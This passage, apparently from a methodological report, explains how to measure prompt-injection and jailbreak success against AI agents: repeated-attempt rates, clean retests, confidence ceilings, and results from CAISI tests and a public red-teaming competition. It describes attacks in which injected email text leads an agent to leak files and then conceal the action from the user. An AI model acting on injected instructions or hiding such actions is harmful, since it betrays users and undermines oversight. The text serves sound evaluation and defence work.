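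A tester can also apply the rule to the target, by running the whole attack k times and requiring it to work every time. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that works once by chance. This is true if both would do the same damage, but an attacker who can try again may not need reliability. The researchers accept this in an appendix, where they say that counting any success in a series is appropriate if the attacker is satisfied with one. If the email attack works 5 per cent of the time, a tester who required even two successes in a row would accept it in only one of every 400 reviews, on average.

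### When the tester has searched for the attack

The intervals above apply to an attack that the tester chose before seeing any results. Testers often search through many attacks and report the ones that worked, which changes what the count proves.

Suppose the tester tries 200 attacks once each, with a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of failures as successes. If none of the attacks works, she should still expect two reported successes, and she has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one. If her report mentions only the two successes, readers can't tell that the judge's error rate could explain them.

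A perfect judge would remove these false successes, but the tester would still overestimate the rate of whichever attack did best. Suppose she writes 20 versions of the injected message and runs 20 trials of each, and every version has a true rate of 10 per cent. On average, each version succeeds twice, but the best one succeeds nearly five times, for an apparent rate of about 24 per cent. In about one such search in five, the best version succeeds at least six times, so its exact interval starts at 11.9 per cent or higher and excludes the true rate. The interval accounts for chance within one version's trials, but not for her choosing the best of 20 versions.

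She can correct for this by taking the best version from the search, running a new set of trials whose size she has fixed in advance, and calculating the success rate from the new trials only. In this example, the chosen version would succeed about twice in 20 new trials, like all the others. The successes from the search still count towards an existence claim if she can verify them, even if the retest produces none.

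Stopping at the first success similarly exaggerates the rate. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 10 per cent. A tester who repeats it until it works, then divides one by the number of trials, will report 26 per cent on average. If the attack works on the first trial, she will report 100 per cent.

### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who needs only one success cares about the chance that any of several attempts will work. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which gives

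chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When n × p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to n × p. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at a success rate of 1 in 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, even though n × p is 1.

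Any uncertainty about p makes this figure uncertain too. After one success in 20 trials, the tester's interval for the rate runs from 0.13 to 24.9 per cent, so an attacker with 20 attempts could have anywhere from a 2.5 to a 99.7 per cent chance of success. If she put only the observed rate of 5 per cent into the formula, she would report a 64 per cent chance and leave out that range. Her trials show that the attack can work, but she still knows almost nothing about how likely it is to work within another 20 attempts.

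The formula also shows how much a success rate can depend on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B, an older model. A new attack method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and an established one on 31 per cent, but the new method used 392 responses to each request and the established method used one. If a request draws a harmful response only 1 per cent of the time, 392 attempts still have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is more effective.

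A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, an attack that never works also has a 98 per cent chance of at least one reported success in 392 attempts.

### When the repeated-attempt formula fails

The formula requires the same p for every attempt, but a test usually covers many cases, such as different files to steal or different harmful requests. An attack may work often on some of them and almost never on others. Suppose it works 10 per cent of the time on half the cases and never on the rest. The average rate is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts success on 99 per cent of cases within 100 attempts each, but the attack can succeed on at most half of them.

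Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this effect in data from repeated attacks on several companies' models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of at least one success rose as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose much more slowly for most models, because the easy requests soon succeeded and the remaining ones had very low success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down.

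Differences between cases can also matter when the average rate stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at different settings of a Llama 2 model. Raising the temperature left the average success rate per response near 20 per cent, except at the highest temperatures, but increased the share of requests with at least one success. This happened because more requests had moved from a rate of practically zero to one slightly above it, a change that matters little in one attempt but a lot over 49.

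A tester can avoid a misleading average by applying the formula to each case separately and then averaging the results. With few trials per case, however, this usually errs in the opposite direction. An attack with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent on some case has about a 61 per cent chance of failing in all of 100 trials. The tester would then estimate the rate as zero and predict that the attack will never succeed on that case, although 1,000 attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

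In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error. They ran three attack methods on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and scored the results with two judges. They used 100 trials per request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. When they applied the formula to each request's observed success rate, the predictions missed the measured share by 12.04 percentage points on average. In one case the formula predicted 77 per cent when the measured share was 93 per cent.

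Their own method assumes that the rates for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one, and estimates the curve's shape from all the counts together. A request with no successes in 100 trials then gets a range of plausible low rates instead of zero. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

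predicted share within N attempts = 1 − (1 − observed share within n attempts) × (n / N)^α

The exponent α is smaller when more requests have success rates close to zero, so extra attempts help the attacker less. If an attack has succeeded on 80 per cent of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the predicted share within 1,000 attempts is about 94 per cent. This method reduced the average error to 1.66 points.

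The method has narrower support than that figure suggests. An estimate of α applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests that produced it. Feng and colleagues also treat the judge's randomness as part of each attempt, so some of the successes they try to predict may be false alarms. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured share within 1,000 attempts was 98 per cent when scored by one judge and 88 per cent when scored by the other.

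Ranking attacks by a single attempt can be misleading. In their data, the attack method that did worse against GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt per request had overtaken its rival by 15 attempts. This can happen if, for example, one attack always works on a fifth of cases and never on the others, while another works 5 per cent of the time on every case. With one attempt, the success rates are 20 and 5 per cent. With 15 attempts, the first attack's rate is still 20 per cent, but the second's has risen to 54 per cent.

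The formula also fails when one attempt affects the next. An attacker may learn from failures, a defender may block the sender after the third message, and earlier attempts in a conversation may influence later ones. To measure what a series of attempts achieves, a tester can treat the whole series as one trial and run it repeatedly from the same starting state. If 4 of 20 series include a success, the exact interval for the series' success rate is 5.7 to 43.7 per cent. This calculation does not assume that the attempts within a series are independent.

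## What failed attempts and clean retests prove

An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). So if the developer of the email agent makes a change that does nothing, the tester still has more than one chance in three of a clean retest. If the developer tries five useless changes and the tester reruns her 20 trials after each, the chance of at least one clean retest is 89 per cent.

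A clean result can still support an absence claim if the claim includes an upper limit on the attack's success rate. After 20 failures in 20 trials, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 13.9 per cent. After 300 failures in 300 trials, the limit drops to about 1 per cent at the same confidence level.

### The rule of three

The rule starts from (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent trials all fail. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The ceiling is the rate at which its probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

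(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives a shortcut:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3 / n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this rule of three for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The rule is slightly pessimistic for small samples, giving an upper limit of 15 per cent for 20 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with those records ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

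The exact intervals given earlier for counts of successes allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. A claim of absence depends only on the upper end, so the rule of three allows the whole 5 per cent there. The two-sided method gives a ceiling of 16.8 per cent after 20 clean trials. Researchers should report which method they used.

The ceiling also applies only to successes that the judge detects. If the judge misses 40 per cent of real successes, as GPT-4o-mini did on the human-labelled INFUSE runs, the ceiling on the real success rate after 300 clean trials rises from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

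An attacker who can keep trying may still be likely to succeed even when the ceiling on the success rate is low. If the true rate is at the ceiling, the chance of n failures in a row is 5 per cent, so an attacker with n attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Three hundred clean trials therefore can't rule out a 95 per cent chance of success for an attacker who sends 300 emails. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, the tester would need about 5,840 clean trials.

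However, the ceiling is not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a new contrast agent, which doctors give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8 per cent. That is 12 times the known risk of the old agent, although the data give no evidence that the new one is more dangerous. Winkler and colleagues started from the old agent's record, added the 167 patients, and estimated the new agent's risk at 0.022 per cent.

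A tester can use prior knowledge in the same way. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a repair eliminated the email attack and that it did nothing, leaving the success rate at 5 per cent. Twenty clean trials lower the chance that the repair did nothing from 50 to 26 per cent, and 59 lower it to just under 5 per cent. These results depend on her starting assumption, and a developer with more faith in the repair would start with a lower chance that it did nothing. Winkler and colleagues found that even starting assumptions meant to be neutral gave very different upper limits when the count was zero. In a disputed report, it is safer to give the ceiling and state any prior assumption separately.

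### Comparing results before and after a repair

A retest is more informative when the tester compares it with trials on the unrepaired system. Suppose an attack succeeded in 6 of 20 trials before a repair and in none of 20 afterwards. Fisher's exact test asks how surprising this split would be if the repair had changed nothing. In that case, the six successes could equally well have fallen on any six of the 40 trials. The chance that all six fell in the first 20 is

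20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 × 15/35 ≈ 0.01

A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided result in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is good evidence that the rate fell, but it doesn't show that it fell to zero. An attack that still worked 10 per cent of the time would have a 12 per cent chance of a clean retest.

If the attack succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials before the repair, the same clean retest gives a p-value of about 0.49, so the trials don't show whether the repair worked.

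| Successes before repair | Successes after repair | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.49 |
| 2 of 20 | 0 of 68 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 20 | 0 of 380 | 0.05 |
| 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.06 |

The attack on the email agent succeeded once in 20 trials, so the tester would need 380 clean trials after the repair to bring the p-value down to 0.05. She would do better to run more trials on the old version too, while she still has access to it, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the attack used to work.

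If the tester chose the message because it did best in a search, that score probably overstates the message's true success rate, and a retest would tend to show a drop even if the repair did nothing. The success rate for the old version should therefore come from new trials.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should shift someone's belief between two possible failure rates. Here a failure means a harmful output, so it corresponds to a successful attack. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For a clean result in n trials,

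likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

Multiplying the odds in favour of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the test gave no evidence for either rate over the other. Kaur usually sets the lower rate at half the higher one, because a 50 per cent reduction is a common claim in safety reports.

A clean run of several hundred prompts can be strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Take a clean run on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the two candidate failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44 per cent chance. If the rates are instead 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.073, and the chance of the higher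 rate falls to 7 per cent.

Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. If the higher of two candidate failure rates is below about 14 in a million, a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve its odds. For failures rarer than that, she argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

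Her claims table gives the number of clean, independent trials each claim needs. The rows about odds compare the rate at the top of each column with half that rate.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
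| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row uses the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by the rate to get roughly the number of trials. A clean test of any size also supports an upper limit on the failure rate. For 520 prompts that limit is 1 in 174, so a laboratory worried about failures at 1 in 10,000 can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 174. The required shift in the odds depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be, and Kaur derives that requirement separately.

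Comparing a halved success rate with an unchanged one is a demanding test for a repair that its developer expects to eliminate an attack. If an attack that used to work 5 per cent of the time fails in all 59 trials after the repair, the evidence favours "eliminated" over "unchanged" by about 20 to 1, but "halved" over "unchanged" by less than 5 to 1. Anyone who reports a likelihood ratio therefore has to state which two rates they compared.

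Comparing two systems takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts on each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6 per cent.

### How one failure can favour the lower rate

Kaur's formulas show that one failure in many trials can be evidence for the lower of two failure rates. In 520 prompts, a system should produce about five failures if its rate is 1 per cent, and between two and three if its rate is 0.5 per cent. The chance of exactly one failure is 2.8 per cent at the higher rate and 19 per cent at the lower one, so that result favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1.

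| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

A single failure switches which rate it favours when the higher rate is about 2.7 in 1,000, where it is equally likely at both rates. When the higher rate is half that, 1.33 in 1,000, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, each about 1.4 to 1. Kaur calls this the crossing rate. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only above this rate. Larger tests have a lower crossing rate, about 7 in a million with 100,000 prompts.

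None of this weakens the claim that the attack can work. A verified failure shows that the system can fail, even when the results also suggest that failures are rarer than the tester feared. Kaur treats whether the system can fail and how often it fails as separate questions, and warns against comparing the strength of a clean result on one with the strength of a failure on the other. If the email agent leaks the file once in 520 trials, the tester can report both that the attack works and that it probably works less than 1 per cent of the time.

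Anyone can check Kaur's formulas, and she calls the mathematics elementary. It is less clear how well they apply to real systems. The paper is a preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security vendor, and it assumes failure rates based on published estimates instead of measuring them. A laboratory can therefore use the table to find how many prompts it would need if harmful outputs occurred at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but not to find out whether they occur at that rate.

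The formulas also assume independent trials, but prompts in a benchmark are often rewordings of one another. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and ρ measures how alike their results are. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. This raises the ceiling after a clean run from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent.

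### Why the old attack is a weak test of a repair

Suppose the developer trains the email agent to recognise the exact message the tester used. Three hundred clean trials would then show that this message no longer works from the tested starting state, but an attacker could write a different message that the agent might not recognise.

In ordinary software too, stopping the original exploit is not enough to establish that a repair works. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair vulnerable programs while other agents attacked them. They examined 524 intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working and the software did not change between tests. In 92 of them, at least one other exploit succeeded. The intervals include unfinished repairs and often come from the same session, so 92 in 524 is not a failure rate for finished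 repairs.

Attacks adapted to a defence can produce a much larger gap. *SecOPD* (2026) reports tests of Meta-SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time and a basic adapted attack 5.5 per cent. PISmith, one of the automated attack tools mentioned earlier, succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time after training against the defence, compared with 97.9 per cent when there was no defence. A tester who had tried only the basic attack would have thought Meta-SecAlign was highly effective. The paper promotes a rival defence, but it also reports a test of that defence against a separately trained PISmith attacker, which succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time.

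Comparisons between fixed and adapted attacks can exaggerate the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adapted attacks succeeded up to 50.0 per cent of the time against defences that fixed attacks had rarely beaten. But it ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adapted ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so part of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

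The attacker's strength matters, as well as whether it adapts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that Siren, the only open-source adaptive attacker they could reproduce, rarely succeeded even against older models. Their own attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes, got past models that had looked robust on public tests, and it did better when built from more capable models. A clean result against Siren would therefore have given a false impression of the same models. The researchers switched off the protections that surround Gemini in normal use and gave the attacker harmless goals, so their results show how well models resist injected instructions, not how easily someone could harm a user.

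A clean result can also become outdated when the model changes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a simple persuasion attack succeeded 0.42 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent against the point release that followed.

### What a failed search for new attacks proves

A tester who wants to claim more than "this message no longer works" has to search for new attacks on the repaired system. If the search finds nothing, the repair may be good or the search may be poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, ran the attack tool PISmith against its own defended models. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never found a successful attack to learn from. The paper does not report this as robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

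Kaur suggests telling the two explanations apart by running the search on a system known to be vulnerable. The email tester can use the unrepaired agent for this. If her search can't break that agent either, its failure against the repaired one is almost no evidence that the repair worked. A single failed search can be strong evidence that an agent is sound if the search usually breaks vulnerable agents and seldom breaks sound ones. In Kaur's invented example, a search succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, so one failed search shifts the odds toward safe by a factor of 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. This calculation counts each complete search as one trial, however many messages it sends.

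Counting the messages instead can make a result look more precise than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the leak rate below 1 in 5,000, but the rule assumes independent trials, and the attacker based new messages on earlier failures. A better reason for confidence is that the filter works whatever the attacker persuades the model to write, as long as it can recognise the secret in the answer.

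Developers can also use the Good-Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, to gauge how likely a system is to fail in a way that nobody has yet seen. The estimate is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If eight types appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new one is about 0.8 per cent.

An ordinary confidence limit on this estimate is valid only if the number of sessions is fixed in advance. A developer who checks the limit after every session and stops once it looks low enough has many chances to stop too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. It was also tighter than the Good-Turing limits they compared it with on records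 of real coding sessions. The method assumes that the test sessions resemble those after release, or that the developer can correct for a known difference. That assumption fails when an attacker looks for unusual inputs.

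## What repeated-attack experiments and competitions have found

When experimenters repeat attacks, they usually find that success rates are high for a few attacks or tasks and near zero for many others, so the average rate describes neither group well.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, is an early example. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI staff tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. They gave the agent ordinary office jobs and hid instructions for one of five malicious tasks in the data it would read. The tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each attack to 80 per cent with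 25.

If every case had the same 57 per cent success rate, the attack would fail all 25 times in fewer than one case in a billion, but in the experiment it did so in about a fifth of cases. An attack that almost never worked on a fifth of cases and worked about 71 per cent of the time on the rest would produce both the overall rate and the share of cases where every attempt failed. Other mixtures would also fit. CAISI also found that attacks succeeded far more often on some of the five tasks than on others, and it warned against ignoring a harmful task because its success rate is low.

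The success rate also depends on how much work the attacker puts into a particular model. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this version of Claude using some of the office jobs in the AgentDojo benchmark, and tested the attacks on jobs they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which the attackers had not used to develop them. Reporting only the strongest attack of each kind probably raises both figures slightly, but it can't explain the 70-point gap.

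### Most attacks rarely work and a few usually do

CAISI's averages show that success rates differ between cases, but not how they vary from one attack to the next. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured that variation in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had a model write 384 different attacks, ran each one 50 times against the same target, and calculated a success rate for each. Most of the rates were near zero, but a smaller group of attacks succeeded much more often.

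The average of these 384 rates estimates the same quantity as an ordinary test that tries each attack once, but a single try is a poor guide to how often any particular attack succeeds. When Freenor and colleagues used their results to improve the model that wrote the attacks, comparing attacks by their success rates over repeated tries produced a bigger improvement than comparing them by a single success or failure.

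Fifty runs are still too few to show that an attack never works, because an attack with no successes in 50 trials could have a true success rate of up to 5.8 per cent. The experiment also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the attacker, the target and the judge. If the judge tended to misclassify certain answers, it could have repeated the same error across many of an attack's 50 runs, making an ineffective attack look reliable.

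A tester with a limited number of trials has to choose between trying many attacks and repeating a few. Suppose 5 per cent of her attacks work 80 per cent of the time and the rest work 1 per cent of the time. With 2,000 trials, she could run 40 attacks 50 times each and expect to include two of the reliable ones. Alternatively, she could run 1,000 attacks once each, then run the roughly 50 that succeeded another 20 times each. About 40 of those 50 would be reliable, and she would miss about ten reliable attacks that failed on their only try. The success rates she reports should come only from the second round.

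### What a best-of-several rate measures

A one-shot rate is the share of requests or tasks on which a single attempt succeeds, while a best-of-several rate is the share on which at least one of a set number of attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these are different quantities, and that comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. More data would make both rates more precise, but they still would not be comparable.

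A large study by Chu and colleagues tested 17 ways of getting chatbots to comply with harmful requests. For each method, the study counted a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but the baseline, a plain request with no attack technique, got only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B, an old model and one of the safest in the study, the baseline succeeded on 31 per cent of requests and the best method on 88 per cent.

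When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts each at a high temperature, the success rate rose to 83 per cent. Most of the 17 methods had scored below 60 per cent on the same model, so much of the apparent advantage of the better methods may have come from the extra attempts. The difference between 83 and 88 per cent means little because the two studies used different judges. Some of the 160 requests were also not harmful. In the category for political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying with only one request in ten would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

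Changing a setting can also change one rate while barely affecting the other, as temperature did in the Llama 2 experiment described earlier. Many individual requests in that experiment became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures. Suppose a higher temperature raises one request's success rate from 0 to 2 per cent and lowers another's from 50 to 48 per cent. The one-shot average stays at 25 per cent. Over 49 attempts, the second request is practically certain to succeed at least once at either temperature, but the first request's chance rises from zero to 63 per cent, so the best-of-49 average rises from 50 to 81 per cent.

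Before comparing the old and new versions of the email agent to see whether a change made it safer, a developer therefore needs to decide how many attempts an attacker is likely to get. The developer can avoid choosing a single number by reporting the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts.

### A competition against 13 models

The experiments described so far used attacks written by a few researchers or a model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have since been replaced by newer versions.

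The competition had 41 scenarios, divided among agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file, and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed that action and then wrote a final reply that hid it from the user. Code checked the action, and a model judged the reply.

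Participants could try an attack and watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Over all models, the rate is 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. The requirement that the model also conceal the harmful action lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, nearly twice its headline rate, and hid it in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in only about a quarter of the cases where it acted. If the email agent forwarded the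 confidential file and then mentioned this in its summary, the competition would count the attack as a failure, even though the file would have left the company.

### What a rate over self-chosen attempts can mean

The competition strongly supports an existence claim for each of the 13 models and gives fairly good evidence about which models were easier to break. Participants saw each model under a random name, most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between a model's success rate and its number of attackers. Differences in who attacked each model are therefore unlikely to explain the seventeenfold difference between the most and least robust models.

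The rates are much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use, because the attempts were not a random sample of attacks. Participants abandoned some ideas, reworked others and moved between models and scenarios as they liked. Someone who tries hundreds of careless drafts lowers a model's rate, while someone who adapts a working attack to new scenarios raises it. In the researchers' selection of winning attacks, one person had 63 successes with near-copies of a single attack, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

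This also makes the published confidence intervals too narrow. The reported success rate against tool-using agents is 4.82 per cent, with an interval of 4.68 to 4.96 per cent, which is about the right width if attempts are independent. But each participant made 585 attempts on average. If the results of one person's attempts had a correlation of only 0.01, the correction for related trials described earlier would make the interval 2.6 times as wide, or about 4.5 to 5.2 per cent. A few skilled people made a disproportionate share of the contributions, so the real uncertainty is probably even larger.

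A reader also cannot convert the success rate per attempt into the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If every attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were spread evenly across scenarios, about 80 per cent of the scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 (35 per cent) did. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but the more likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder than others, as in CAISI's experiment.

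The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, which had the lowest attack success rates, at least half of the attacks that had already worked did so again. Some attacks can therefore work reliably even when the rate over all attempts is low. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.5 had had a 0.5 per cent chance, only about 1 in 200 reruns would have succeeded. A developer who takes "0.5 per cent" to mean that an attacker needs 200 tries could badly underestimate an attacker who already has one of the successful messages.

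The 44 rerun attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, succeeding between 44 and 81 per cent of the time depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester may therefore learn almost nothing about a stronger model from a large collection of successes against a weak one.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message, because participants knew more about each scenario than most real attackers would. This is reasonable for less informed attackers of the same skill, but not for more capable ones. OpenAI built a copy of the arena and tested GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human participants.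 OpenAI has an interest in showing that its attacker is good, and the two sides may not have had equal numbers of attempts, but the gap is too large to treat the human result as an upper bound.

CAISI's own account of the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, emphasises the attacks and the differences between models more than any single percentage. That seems right, because a competition is a good way to find out what determined people can do to an agent, but its attacks are not a representative sample of what the agent will meet in use.

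### When the attacker is also an AI model

Automated attackers such as GPT-Red make it easy to run a test many times, but they add variation of their own. Erdem (2026) measured this variation in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* by running four models 100 times each, with the same instructions, against the same deliberately vulnerable server. The server did not use a language model, so any difference between one model's runs came from the attacker and the software around it.

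Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. Earlier studies of this kind typically used one to ten runs per model. In ten runs, an attacker with GPT-4o-mini's success rate would succeed three to eight times about 95 per cent of the time, so a study that small could make it look either weak or strong.

The models also failed in different ways. The Qwen model declared itself finished too early in 52 runs, while GPT-4o-mini ran out of its allowed 25 steps in 23. A higher step limit might have raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate without much effect on Qwen's. Among the three models that ran at the same temperature, the number of different approaches ranged from 48 in Gemini's 100 runs to 98 in GPT-4o-mini's. A tester who wants to repeat an attack exactly should therefore save and replay the AI attacker's messages, because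 running the attacker again will probably produce a different attack.

Claude Sonnet 4's success rate depends heavily on how incomplete trials are classified. All 39 of its failures were runs that stopped because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. An early draft of the paper recorded these server errors as refusals by the model, and Erdem found the mistake when he checked the full logs. If the interrupted runs count as failures, the success rate is 61 per cent, with an exact interval of about 51 to 71 per cent. Without them it is 61 out of 61, with an interval of 94 to 100 per cent. Excluding them is fair only if the interruptions were unrelated to how a run was going, but a long, difficult run has more time to be interrupted.

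The comparison between models has other weaknesses. Erdem set the temperature to 0.3 for three models but accidentally left Claude at 1.0, and the Qwen model had access to more of its earlier work than the others. The study is better evidence that repeated runs differ than that any one model is the most reliable attacker.

### How developers report success by number of attempts

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Several recent cards report how often prompt injections succeed after different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test had a success rate against that model of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100.

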